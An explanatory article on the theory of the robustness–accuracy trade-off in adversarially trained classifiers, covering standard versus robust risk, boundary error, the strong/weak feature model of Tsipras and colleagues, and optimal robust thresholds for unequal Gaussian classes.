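# The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in classifiers: theoretical models and their reach

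## Standard risk, robust risk and what counts as a trade-off

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Machine learning produces such rules by fitting them to labelled examples, and the usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of new inputs that the rule labels correctly. In the early 2010s researchers found that a highly accurate image classifier can fail when someone changes an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. They call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, and a classifier robust if such small alterations do not make it err.

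Training methods that make classifiers more robust have tended to make them less accurate on unaltered inputs. Theorists studying the robustness–accuracy trade-off try to determine when this loss is unavoidable and what causes it, and their answers depend heavily on the definitions they use.

### The two risks

In binary classification each input x is a list of d numbers, for instance the pixel values of an image, and its label y is either −1 or +1. Pairs (x, y) come from a fixed probability distribution, which a learner sees only through examples. A classifier f gives every possible x one of the two labels. Its standard risk is the probability that it errs on a pair drawn from the distribution:

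R_std(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Standard accuracy is 1 − R_std(f).

Now suppose that an attacker who knows both the classifier and the input x may add a perturbation δ to it. The perturbation must satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget and ‖δ‖ is the norm of δ. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, and most papers use one of two. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of δ₁² + … + δ_d², so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few coordinates or spread it thinly over many. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε at once. The two norms differ greatly in high dimensions, since a change of ε in every coordinate has ℓ2 length ε√d, or about 55ε for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers.

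The robust risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation makes the classifier err:

R_rob(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Robust accuracy is 1 − R_rob(f, ε). When ε = 0, the robust risk R_rob(f, ε) equals the standard risk (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*). The label y stays that of the original input, however the attacker changes the input. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, discusses this convention alongside others that allow the true label to change too.

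When the distribution is fully known, the classifier with the lowest possible standard risk is easy to describe. This Bayes classifier outputs the more probable label at each input:

f_Bayes(x) = +1 if Pr(y = +1 | x) ≥ 1/2, and −1 otherwise

The Bayes classifier chooses a label for each x separately. Its risk need not be zero, since the same x may occur with either label. The optimal robust classifier, the one with the lowest robust risk, cannot be chosen point by point, because its output at one point affects its errors at every point within the attacker's reach. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with three classes on a line, each a bell curve, with shares of 35, 30 and 35 per cent. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval around the centre to the middle class. In their example, a classifier that never outputs the middle class has a lower robust risk, because it has one boundary for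 the attacker to exploit instead of two.

### Adversarial training and the lost accuracy

Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ of a classifier so as to minimise its average loss L on the training examples, where the loss is a smooth stand-in for counting errors. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed perturbation of each example:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

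The inner maximum is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimisation is training against that attack. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for deep neural networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) approximated the attack by projected gradient descent. They moved each input a small step in a direction that raises the loss, pulled it back inside the budget if it had left, and repeated. They then updated the network on the altered inputs.

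On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached a standard accuracy of 95.2 per cent with ordinary training. After adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, it reached 87.3 per cent on unaltered images and 45.8 per cent under the strongest attack they reported. (An attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so the last figure is an upper estimate of robust accuracy.)

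The loss of eight points on unaltered images was puzzling because adversarial training was widely seen as the ultimate form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training examples, and so was expected to improve accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that it did help when training examples were few, most visibly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As they added examples, the benefit shrank and then reversed, and on the full training sets standard accuracy fell as the budget grew. They asked whether the training method or the goal of robustness itself caused this loss, and most of the later theory addresses that question.

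The loss of accuracy has persisted. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinarily trained ones. For the 90 that could be matched to an ordinarily trained classifier with exactly the same architecture, accuracy was on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget.

### Boundary error

The two risks stand in a simple relation, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the starting point of their analysis. Take the event that some allowed perturbation makes f err, and split it according to what f does with the unaltered input. Either f already mislabels x, in which case the zero perturbation is enough and the event has certainly occurred. Or f labels x correctly, but a point within distance ε lies on the other side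 of the decision boundary, the surface where the output of f switches. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

R_rob(f, ε) = R_std(f) + R_bdy(f, ε)

The last term is the boundary error, the probability that f classifies an input correctly but an attacker can push that input across the boundary within the budget. Zhang and colleagues also built a training method, TRADES, that weights the two terms separately.

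Since the boundary error is never negative, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, for any classifier on any distribution. This inequality is not a trade-off, because it compares two accuracies of the same classifier. A trade-off exists when moving to a classifier with lower robust risk means accepting a higher standard risk. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the gap between 87.3 and 45.8 per cent is boundary error, and a theory of trade-offs is needed to explain the drop from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent.

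The identity also does not imply that lowering one term raises the other. If two clusters of points lie far apart, many boundaries separate them without error, and a boundary midway between them has less boundary error than one that passes right next to a cluster. Choosing the midway boundary therefore improves robustness without reducing accuracy.

### A task with alternating labels

Zhang and colleagues also constructed a one-dimensional task in which the two goals do conflict. Inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into an even number of pieces of width ε, whose labels alternate between −1 and +1, starting with −1. Every input determines its label, so the Bayes classifier never errs. But each piece is only as wide as the attacker's budget, so the attacker can flip this classifier's output at any point by moving the input into a neighbouring piece. A classifier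 that always outputs +1 errs on half the inputs, and no perturbation can change its output.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Boundary error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant classifier | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Could some cleverer classifier combine the two advantages? Pairing up the points shows that none can. Match each x in a piece labelled −1 with x + ε, which lies in the next piece and has the label +1. The attacker can move either point onto the other. If f labels both correctly, it makes no standard error on the pair but errs on both points under attack. If f gives both the same label, it makes one standard error and at least one error under attack. If it labels both wrongly, it errs on both with or without an attack. In every case the standard errors and the errors under attack add up to at least two per pair, that is, one per point, and therefore

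R_std(f) + R_rob(f, ε) ≥ 1 for every classifier f

Robust risk is at least as large as standard risk, so it cannot fall below 1/2 here, and the constant classifier is an optimal robust classifier.

An intermediate classifier can follow the alternating labels from 0 up to a point t, at the end of a piece labelled +1, and output +1 from there on. Its standard risk is then (1 − t)/2 and its robust risk is (1 + t)/2, which sum to 1. Classifiers that stop following the labels partway through a piece labelled −1 give the values in between.

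Each classifier can be plotted as a point whose first coordinate is its standard risk and whose second is its robust risk. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, call an achievable point Pareto optimal if no other achievable point is at least as low in both risks. These points form the Pareto frontier, along which one risk can't be lowered without raising the other. In the alternating task the frontier is the straight segment from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2), so each percentage point gained in robust accuracy lowers standard accuracy by one percentage point.

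Whether the two risks conflict depends on how wide the pieces are relative to the budget. With the same alternating labels but four pieces of width 0.25 and a budget of 0.05, the attacker succeeds against the Bayes classifier only within 0.05 of one of the three label changes, so its robust risk is 0.3. No classifier has a lower robust risk, because the attacker can move two points 0.1 apart on opposite sides of a label change to their midpoint, where f can output only one label and so is wrong for one of them. The Bayes classifier therefore minimises both risks, and the frontier is the single point (0, 0.3). There is no trade-off, even though the Bayes classifier loses 30 percentage points of accuracy under attack.

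### Three claims under one name

"Robustness costs accuracy" can mean at least three things, and papers that appear to disagree are sometimes discussing different ones.

A population trade-off exists when no classifier minimises both standard and robust risk for the given distribution and budget. The alternating task with pieces of width ε has such a trade-off. Because it is a property of the distribution and budget, more data, more computation or a larger network cannot remove it, a point Dobriban and colleagues stress about the trade-off they prove for classes of unequal size. A population trade-off may still be tiny. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that, under regularity conditions and with no restriction on the classifier, the optimal robust boundary approaches the Bayes boundary as ε shrinks.

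A trade-off inside a function class is a weaker claim. It means that no classifier in the set available to the training method, such as the linear classifiers, minimises both risks over that set, although a classifier outside it may be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks with this kind of trade-off and suggested that the trade-off seen in practice might come from the structure of current classifiers rather than from the task, in which case the remedy would be a richer class.

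The remaining claim is that adversarial training on a finite sample may return a classifier with higher standard risk than ordinary training on the same sample, even if the function class contains a classifier with zero standard and robust risk. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved that fitting correctly labelled, perturbed copies of the training examples can have this effect in a linear regression problem whose true function has zero standard and robust error. More data or a different training method could then remove this increase in standard risk.

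Researchers disagree about which of these explains the drop in accuracy in deep networks. Raghunathan and colleagues argue against the first two explanations. If people cannot perceive the perturbations, then an accurate and robust classifier exists, because human vision is one. The function class of deep networks is also unlikely to be too small, since they can fit even randomly labelled data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the training set grew.

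The argument from human vision does not rule out a population trade-off, which requires only that the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one. Humans could be robust and slightly less accurate than the best classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Fitting random labels shows only that a network can match its training points, not that it can represent a function that is correct throughout the neighbourhood of every input.

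The evidence from growing training sets is also hard to interpret, since Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training began to lower standard accuracy as data increased. Both trends can be real if the gap first opens and later narrows, but no finite experiment can directly establish where it ends up.

In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, theory can separate the effects of limited data from a trade-off in the population. Javanmard and colleagues computed the Pareto frontier between standard and robust risk, which no linear estimator can beat even with unlimited data. They also computed the curve that adversarial training achieves with n examples and p parameters, which approaches the frontier as n/p grows. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowers standard risk when there are fewer examples than parameters and raises it when data is plentiful. A population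 trade-off may therefore not appear in a finite sample, and a finite sample can also show a trade-off that is absent from the population.

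## Predictive features that an attacker can reverse

The best-known population trade-off comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who asked why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. In their explanation, a classifier can identify a label almost without error by combining thousands of features that are each barely better than a coin toss. If an attacker can push every one of these features slightly in the wrong direction, a classifier that relies on them becomes wrong almost every time. A classifier that ignores them resists this attack but loses the accuracy they provided.

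### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their model the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The input consists of d + 1 numbers, the features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

Given the label, x₁ is also independent of the other features. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε.

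In an example with d = 10,000, η = 0.03, p = 0.95 and ε = 0.06, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d = 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is right 99.87 per cent of the time.

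Now the attacker subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature. This change is small relative to each feature's standard deviation of 1, but it shifts all the features together, so averaging doesn't cancel it as it does independent noise. The mean of the average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, which is six of the average's standard deviations, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13 per cent. The sign of x₁ still predicts the label with 95 per cent accuracy, because reversing it takes a change of at least 1.

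The Bayes classifier uses all the features. It outputs the sign of

x₁ · log(p/(1 − p)) + 2η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

With these numbers, the first term is about ±2.9 and the second has mean 18y and standard deviation 6, so the weak features nearly always determine the outcome.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
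| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | below 0.6% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

### A bound for every classifier

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues shows that even a more elaborate classifier cannot avoid the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. If ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p).

The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ unchanged. This swaps the distributions of the weak features for the labels +1 and −1. Other attacks may lower accuracy further, so accuracy under this one is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

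Say that the weak features point to the label whose distribution they have. On unaltered inputs they always point to the true label, and under the attack they always point to the wrong one. For any classifier f, define two probabilities:

A = the probability that f contradicts the weak features when x₁ agrees with them

B = the probability that f contradicts the weak features when x₁ disagrees with them

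On an unaltered input, f errs exactly when it contradicts the weak features, and x₁ agrees with them with probability p. Therefore

R_std(f) = pA + (1 − p)B

Under the attack, f is right exactly when it contradicts the weak features. Since x₁ still equals the true label with probability p, it now disagrees with them with probability p, and

accuracy under the attack = (1 − p)A + pB

Multiplying the first equation by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB on the right-hand side. Because p is at least 1/2, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this quantity is at least as large as the accuracy under the attack. Hence

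robust accuracy of f ≤ p/(1 − p) · R_std(f) ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

When p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent standard accuracy can have at most 76 per cent. When p = 1/2, the strong feature carries no information and the factor is 1. The bound then becomes R_std(f) + R_rob(f, ε) ≥ 1, the same inequality as in the task with alternating labels.

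The bound is tight at δ = 1 − p, where it equals p and a classifier that uses only the strong feature attains it. Other classifiers can come close to the bound at other values of δ. For example, one that follows the strong feature with probability 0.2 and the average of the weak features otherwise has 98.9 per cent standard accuracy and 19.1 per cent robust accuracy, where the bound is 21.1 per cent. No classifier can have robust accuracy above p, because the bound is below p when standard accuracy is above p, and robust accuracy never exceeds standard accuracy. Using the strong feature alone is therefore optimal for robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy is about five percentage points below that of the Bayes classifier.

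The proof does not depend on the form of f, so the bound applies to deep networks as well as to linear classifiers, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the features. Later accounts can make the bound seem narrower. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), for instance, present the example only with linear classifiers. Linearity does matter in the second theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns training.

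### Which classifier training finds

Theorem 2.1 does not establish which classifier a training method would pick. Theorem 2.2 identifies it for the soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose weights w minimise the average of max(0, 1 − y w·x) plus a penalty on the squared length of w. The max term, called the hinge loss, is zero only if w·x has the same sign as y and a magnitude of at least 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a penalty that gives w length 1, p ≤ 0.975 and η ≥ 4/√d. At d = 10,000, this requires η ≥ 0.04, slightly more than in the example above.

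Ordinary training then gives a classifier with more than 99 per cent standard accuracy and less than 1 per cent robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. The argument starts from the fact that all weak features must get the same weight. If two weights differed, swapping them would give an equally good solution, and averaging the two solutions would give a better one. The score therefore depends on the weak features only through z, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and variance 1 when η = 4/√d. The score is w₁x₁ + vz, with w₁² + v² = 1.

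Suppose v were below 1/√2. When x₁ had the wrong sign, which happens with probability 1 − p, the weak features would often fail to make up for it, and the hinge loss would average more than 0.016. Putting all the weight on z brings the loss over all cases below 0.0004. Since 0.025 × 0.016 = 0.0004, putting all the weight on z is better whenever p ≤ 0.975. For such p, v is therefore at least 1/√2 and no smaller than w₁. Then z decides the output in more than 99 per cent of cases, and an attacker who reverses z reverses the output.

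Adversarial training minimizes the loss under attack, and the best ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier shifts each feature by ε against the sign of its weight. A weak feature with a positive weight then contributes an amount with mean proportional to η − ε, which is negative. Because the feature lowers the score on average and adds noise, removing it reduces the loss. All the weight goes to x₁, and the resulting classifier has standard and robust accuracy p for every budget below 1. In this model, adversarial training produces a robust classifier with lower standard accuracy, and no amount of data makes ordinary training robust.

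Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Here each pixel is a feature, and its strength is the absolute value of its average product with the label. As in the model, a pixel should help under attack only if its strength exceeds roughly ε. Ordinary training gave weight even to very weak pixels, whereas adversarial training gave none to pixels below a threshold. On the training images, standard accuracy fell from 98.4 to 94.1 per cent and robust accuracy rose from 13.7 to 76.1 per cent. (The published test figures for the adversarially trained classifier are unusable, since they put its robust accuracy above its standard accuracy, which is impossible.)

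They then used ordinary training but supplied only the strongest pixels. As they added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. With few enough pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because changing only the features was enough to trade robust accuracy for standard accuracy. But the experiment covers only linear classifiers on a simple task, and some of the weak correlations may be accidents of a finite training set, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge.

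Dobriban and colleagues derived a cut-off of this kind for two classes with normally distributed features. The optimal linear classifier against an ℓ∞ attack soft-thresholds the mean of each feature. It moves each mean towards zero by ε and drops any feature whose mean is within ε of zero.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) generalized the distinction between strong and weak features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature is any function g that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

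In the numerical example, the strong feature's average product with the label is 0.90, and an attack lowers it to 0.84. For the average of the weak features, which is also a feature once rescaled, the same quantity falls from 0.95 to −0.95. Nothing in ordinary training favors the strong feature, because standard accuracy depends on the values without an attack, and the strong feature's is the lower of the two.

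Ilyas and colleagues point out that the definition of a non-robust feature also covers a robust feature mixed with something useless that an attacker can easily change. Removing the useless part would make the feature robust without reducing accuracy. The presence of non-robust features in this formal sense therefore does not prove that there is a trade-off. A trade-off requires the fragile part to carry information about the label that the robust features lack.

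Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features. Ilyas and colleagues allow for this and cite a construction by Nakkiran. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) introduces the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of network weights. Repairing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy, so the model of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) instead questions whether the noise-like patterns in images are useful in the way ordinary image features are. Experiments on real images, rather than the theorems, have to determine how much of deep networks' vulnerability comes from each source.

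### Which assumptions the trade-off needs

If p = 1, the strong feature alone is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so there is no trade-off, although a classifier can still be fragile. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, studied a linear transformer, a simplified relative of the networks behind language models, which receives labelled examples of a task along with the input it must classify. In their training tasks, one feature always equalled the label and 99 others were weakly related to it. Ordinary training gave 100 per cent standard accuracy and 0 per cent robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 100 per cent for both. When they made the strong feature unreliable, the trade-off returned. Relying on the strong feature lowers standard accuracy by at most 1 − p, which is 0.1 percentage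 points at p = 0.999.

For Theorem 2.1 to describe a real trade-off, the weak features must also be numerous and nearly independent, though the proof uses neither property. With 100 weak features instead of 10,000, their average predicts the label only 62 per cent of the time, and the Bayes classifier is hardly better than the strong feature alone. The theorem still holds, but it rules out no accuracy that a classifier could otherwise have achieved. Even with 10,000 weak features, a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair, given the label, would keep the shared noise from averaging out and reduce the accuracy of their average from 99.87 to about 62 per cent. Requiring so many nearly independent features is a strong assumption about natural data. The model also divides features cleanly into strong and weak, whereas Kumano and colleagues observe that in real datasets they range gradually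 from one to the other.

The required budget is less strict than the theorem suggests. At ε = η the attacker can already shift every weak feature to mean zero, whatever the label. The weak features then carry no information, so no classifier can have robust accuracy above p. The Bayes classifier has at most about 67 per cent robust accuracy at that budget, well below the 95 per cent of the strong feature, and a population trade-off therefore exists from ε = η onwards. The condition ε ≥ 2η serves to prove the steeper bound in which near-perfect standard accuracy forces robust accuracy towards zero. For the average of the weak features, the decline starts earlier still:

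| Budget ε | Average of the weak features, robust accuracy | Strong feature, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

Once ε reaches 1, the attacker can also move x₁ to zero for both labels, and no classifier does better than one that always gives the same output.

The ℓ∞ norm matters most, because it lets the attacker change all 10,000 weak features by as much as it could change one. Changing each of them by 0.06 has an ℓ2 length of 6, whereas moving x₁ to zero has an ℓ2 length of 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can defeat the strong feature but can shift the average of the weak features by only 0.01, and the average remains 97.7 per cent accurate. The average is both more accurate and more robust than the strong feature at every ℓ2 budget, so which features count as robust depends on the attack as well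 as on the data.

An ℓ2 attacker can produce a trade-off in other data. A feature with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.02 predicts the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse it with a change of 0.2. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, analysed tasks in which each class has normally distributed features. If the features are uncorrelated, the Bayes classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance. The optimal robust classifier first adds the same constant to every variance, which reduces the influence of features that are valuable only because they vary little. If all the variances are equal, the two classifiers coincide. Otherwise they can differ, and Kumano proved, as a counterpart of Theorem 2.2, that adversarial training across many tasks brings a sufficiently deep linear transformer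 to the lowest possible robust risk on new tasks, while ordinary training does not, even with unlimited data. Under mild conditions, the adversarially trained transformer also loses standard accuracy in that limit.

Researchers disagree about whether natural data meet these assumptions. Tsipras and colleagues state that no classifier for their task is both robust and very accurate. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) argues that the trade-off seen in practice comes instead from an approximation error of learning algorithms, which would vanish if the algorithms could choose discontinuous functions.

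### Robustness to several attacks at once

Which features are robust depends on the norm that limits the attacker, so defending against one kind of attack can expose a classifier to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved this in the same model. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget 2η can reverse the weak features, while an ℓ1 attacker, whose absolute changes to all features can sum to at most 2, can reverse the strong one.

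After the ℓ∞ attack, an input labelled +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. An input labelled −1 has the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack, which reverses its strong feature and leaves its weak ones unchanged. A classifier cannot tell these two cases apart, so its accuracies on them add up to exactly 1. Its robust risk, averaged over the two kinds of attacker, is at least 1/2, which is no better than that of a classifier that always gives the same output.

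Tramèr and Boneh obtained a similar result for small rotations and translations of an image. They arranged the features on a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions, hiding it among the weak ones. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. With a slightly modified strong feature, the robust risk averaged over this attack and the ℓ∞ attack is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. They caution that distributions like these are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

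In experiments with neural networks, Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 71.0 per cent accuracy under such attacks but only 16.4 per cent under ℓ1 attacks. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks had 66.2 per cent accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image gave 61.1 per cent accuracy against an attacker free to use either, so protecting against both attacks lowered accuracy by five to ten percentage points compared with protecting against one. On MNIST the loss was much larger. Networks trained against a single norm had between 71.8 and 91.1 per cent accuracy under that norm, while a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had 52.4 per cent against all three. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of that loss to the training method, which produced gradients that misled the gradient-based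 attacks used in training but left the network vulnerable to attacks that do not use gradients.

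## Unequal class sizes and the shift of the decision threshold

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, both labels are equally common and the trade-off comes from features that an attacker can reverse. Dobriban and colleagues found a population trade-off in a task where only one direction carries information about the label, so a classifier has no features to choose between. Their trade-off appears when one class is larger than the other, because the most robust classifier then misclassifies more of the smaller class than the most accurate classifier does, to protect the larger one.

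### Two normally distributed classes

The label is +1 with probability π and −1 otherwise. Inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ if their label is +1 and mean −μ if it is −1. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1. The attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, where ε is smaller than m = ‖μ‖, half the distance between the two means.

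Only the position of the input along the line through the means matters. Call it z = x·μ/m. It has variance 1 and mean m for one class and −m for the other. Let q = log((1 − π)/π), which is positive when the class labelled +1 is the smaller one. Then

Bayes classifier: output +1 when z > q/(2m)

optimal robust classifier: output +1 when z > q/(2(m − ε))

The second line is Theorem 4.1 of Dobriban and colleagues. The optimal robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for the problem with each mean moved a distance ε towards the other. When the classes are equally large, q is 0 and both thresholds lie at the midpoint for every ε, so one classifier minimises both risks. With unequal classes, the attack moves the best threshold further towards the smaller class, and no classifier minimises both risks.

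Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with m = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5:

| Classifier | Threshold on z | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Intermediate threshold | 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% |
| Optimal robust classifier | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always −1 | none | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than one that ignores the input and always predicts the larger class. The optimal robust classifier does better than both, but beats the constant one by only 1.4 percentage points. The intermediate threshold achieves three quarters of the reduction in robust risk with a quarter of the loss in standard accuracy.

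An attack moves the optimal threshold because it changes which inputs a small shift in the threshold affects. Without an attack, 0.69 is optimal because raising the threshold slightly from there loses as many correct classifications in the smaller class (+1) as it gains in the larger class (−1). With an attack, a small shift affects the inputs labelled +1 that lie 0.5 above the threshold and those labelled −1 that lie 0.5 below it. The second group is twice as large as the first, so raising the threshold slightly gains two correct classifications for each one it loses.

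The loss of accuracy falls on the smaller class. On unaltered inputs, the Bayes classifier mislabels 38 per cent of the smaller class and 4.5 per cent of the larger one, while the optimal robust classifier mislabels 65 and 0.9 per cent. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves that this gap in error rates is always wider for the optimal robust classifier when the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance but differ in size. The result holds for every ℓp norm with p of at least 1.

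Ordinary classification gets easier as one class becomes more common, since guessing that class is right more often. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) showed in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* that the standard risk of the optimal robust classifier can instead rise as the classes become unequal. In one dimension this happens when ε exceeds m/2. With m = 1 and ε = 0.6, going from equal classes to a 30:70 split lowers the standard risk of the Bayes classifier from 15.9 to 13.9 per cent but raises that of the optimal robust classifier from 15.9 to 17.1 per cent.

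The classes in all these examples overlap heavily. If m is 3 instead of 1, with π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5 as before, the threshold moves only from 0.23 to 0.28, and standard accuracy falls by about a thousandth of a percentage point. A population trade-off still exists, but it is too small to measure in practice.

### Why no other classifier does better

The proof first shows that for any classifier f, some linear classifier does at least as well on both risks. Let S₋ and S₊ be the sets of inputs for which f outputs −1 and +1. On an input labelled +1, f errs if the input lies in S₋, and an attacker can make f err if the input lies within ε of S₋.

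By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least probability of all sets with the same probability under a spherical normal distribution when every point within ε is added. We can therefore replace S₋ with the half-space T₋ where z ≤ a, choosing a so that T₋ has the same probability as S₋ for inputs labelled +1. The standard error on that class stays the same, and its error under attack does not rise. Similarly, we can replace S₊ with the half-space T₊ where z ≥ b, choosing b so that T₊ has the same probability as S₊ for inputs labelled −1.

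These two choices are separate, so they might leave a gap in which the new classifier has no output. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, rules this out. Among all sets with a given probability under class +1, the one with the highest probability under class −1 consists of the points where the density of class −1 is largest relative to that of class +1. This ratio falls steadily as z grows, so the best set is T₋. Writing Pr₋ for probabilities under class −1,

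Pr₋(T₋) + Pr₋(T₊) ≥ Pr₋(S₋) + Pr₋(S₊) = 1

Two half-spaces that face each other can total 1 only if they meet or overlap, which means b ≤ a. Any threshold between b and a then defines a linear classifier whose standard and robust risks are no higher than f's.

It remains to find the best threshold t. The attacker can lower z by at most ε when the label is +1 and raise it by at most ε when the label is −1, so

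R_rob = π · Pr(z ≤ t + ε | y = +1) + (1 − π) · Pr(z ≥ t − ε | y = −1)

Moving each distribution ε towards the other gives the same probabilities as moving the threshold. The expression is therefore the standard risk for classes with means ±(m − ε), for which the Bayes threshold is q/(2(m − ε)).

The argument for replacing f with a linear classifier does not depend on ε, so the same linear classifier is at least as good as f for every budget. Dobriban and colleagues therefore obtain the whole Pareto frontier, which consists of the thresholds from q/(2m) to q/(2(m − ε)).

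They also asked whether a classifier with more complicated regions could come close to the optimum. Theorem 4.3 covers one-dimensional inputs and classifiers whose regions are unions of intervals, with endpoints between −M and M and every interval wider than 2ε. It states that

R_rob(f, ε) ≥ R_std(f_Bayes) + kτ[πD₋² + (1 − π)D₊²]

Here D₋ is the smallest share of class +1 whose output would have to change to make S₋ a half-line, and D₊ is the corresponding share of class −1 for S₊. The constant k is positive but unspecified, and τ = ε · exp(−(M + m)ε − ε²/2).

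Dobriban and colleagues conclude that every nearly optimal robust classifier is almost linear. The inequality supports a weaker claim, because it starts from the Bayes risk rather than the lowest possible robust risk. In the example above, the Bayes risk is 11.2 per cent and the lowest robust risk is 18.6 per cent. Even an optimal robust classifier therefore exceeds the Bayes risk by 7.4 percentage points, so the inequality may still allow D₋ and D₊ to be large. A smaller budget doesn't solve this problem, since the difference between the two risks and τ both shrink in proportion to ε. The proof drops a term for the boundary error that even a half-line has, and keeping it would bring the result closer to the stated conclusion.

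### Attacks on every coordinate

Against an ℓ∞ attack the direction of the boundary can change as well as the threshold. The optimal robust linear classifier of Dobriban and colleagues soft-thresholds the class means, and for classes of any size it outputs the sign of

x·η − q/2, where η is the soft-thresholded μ

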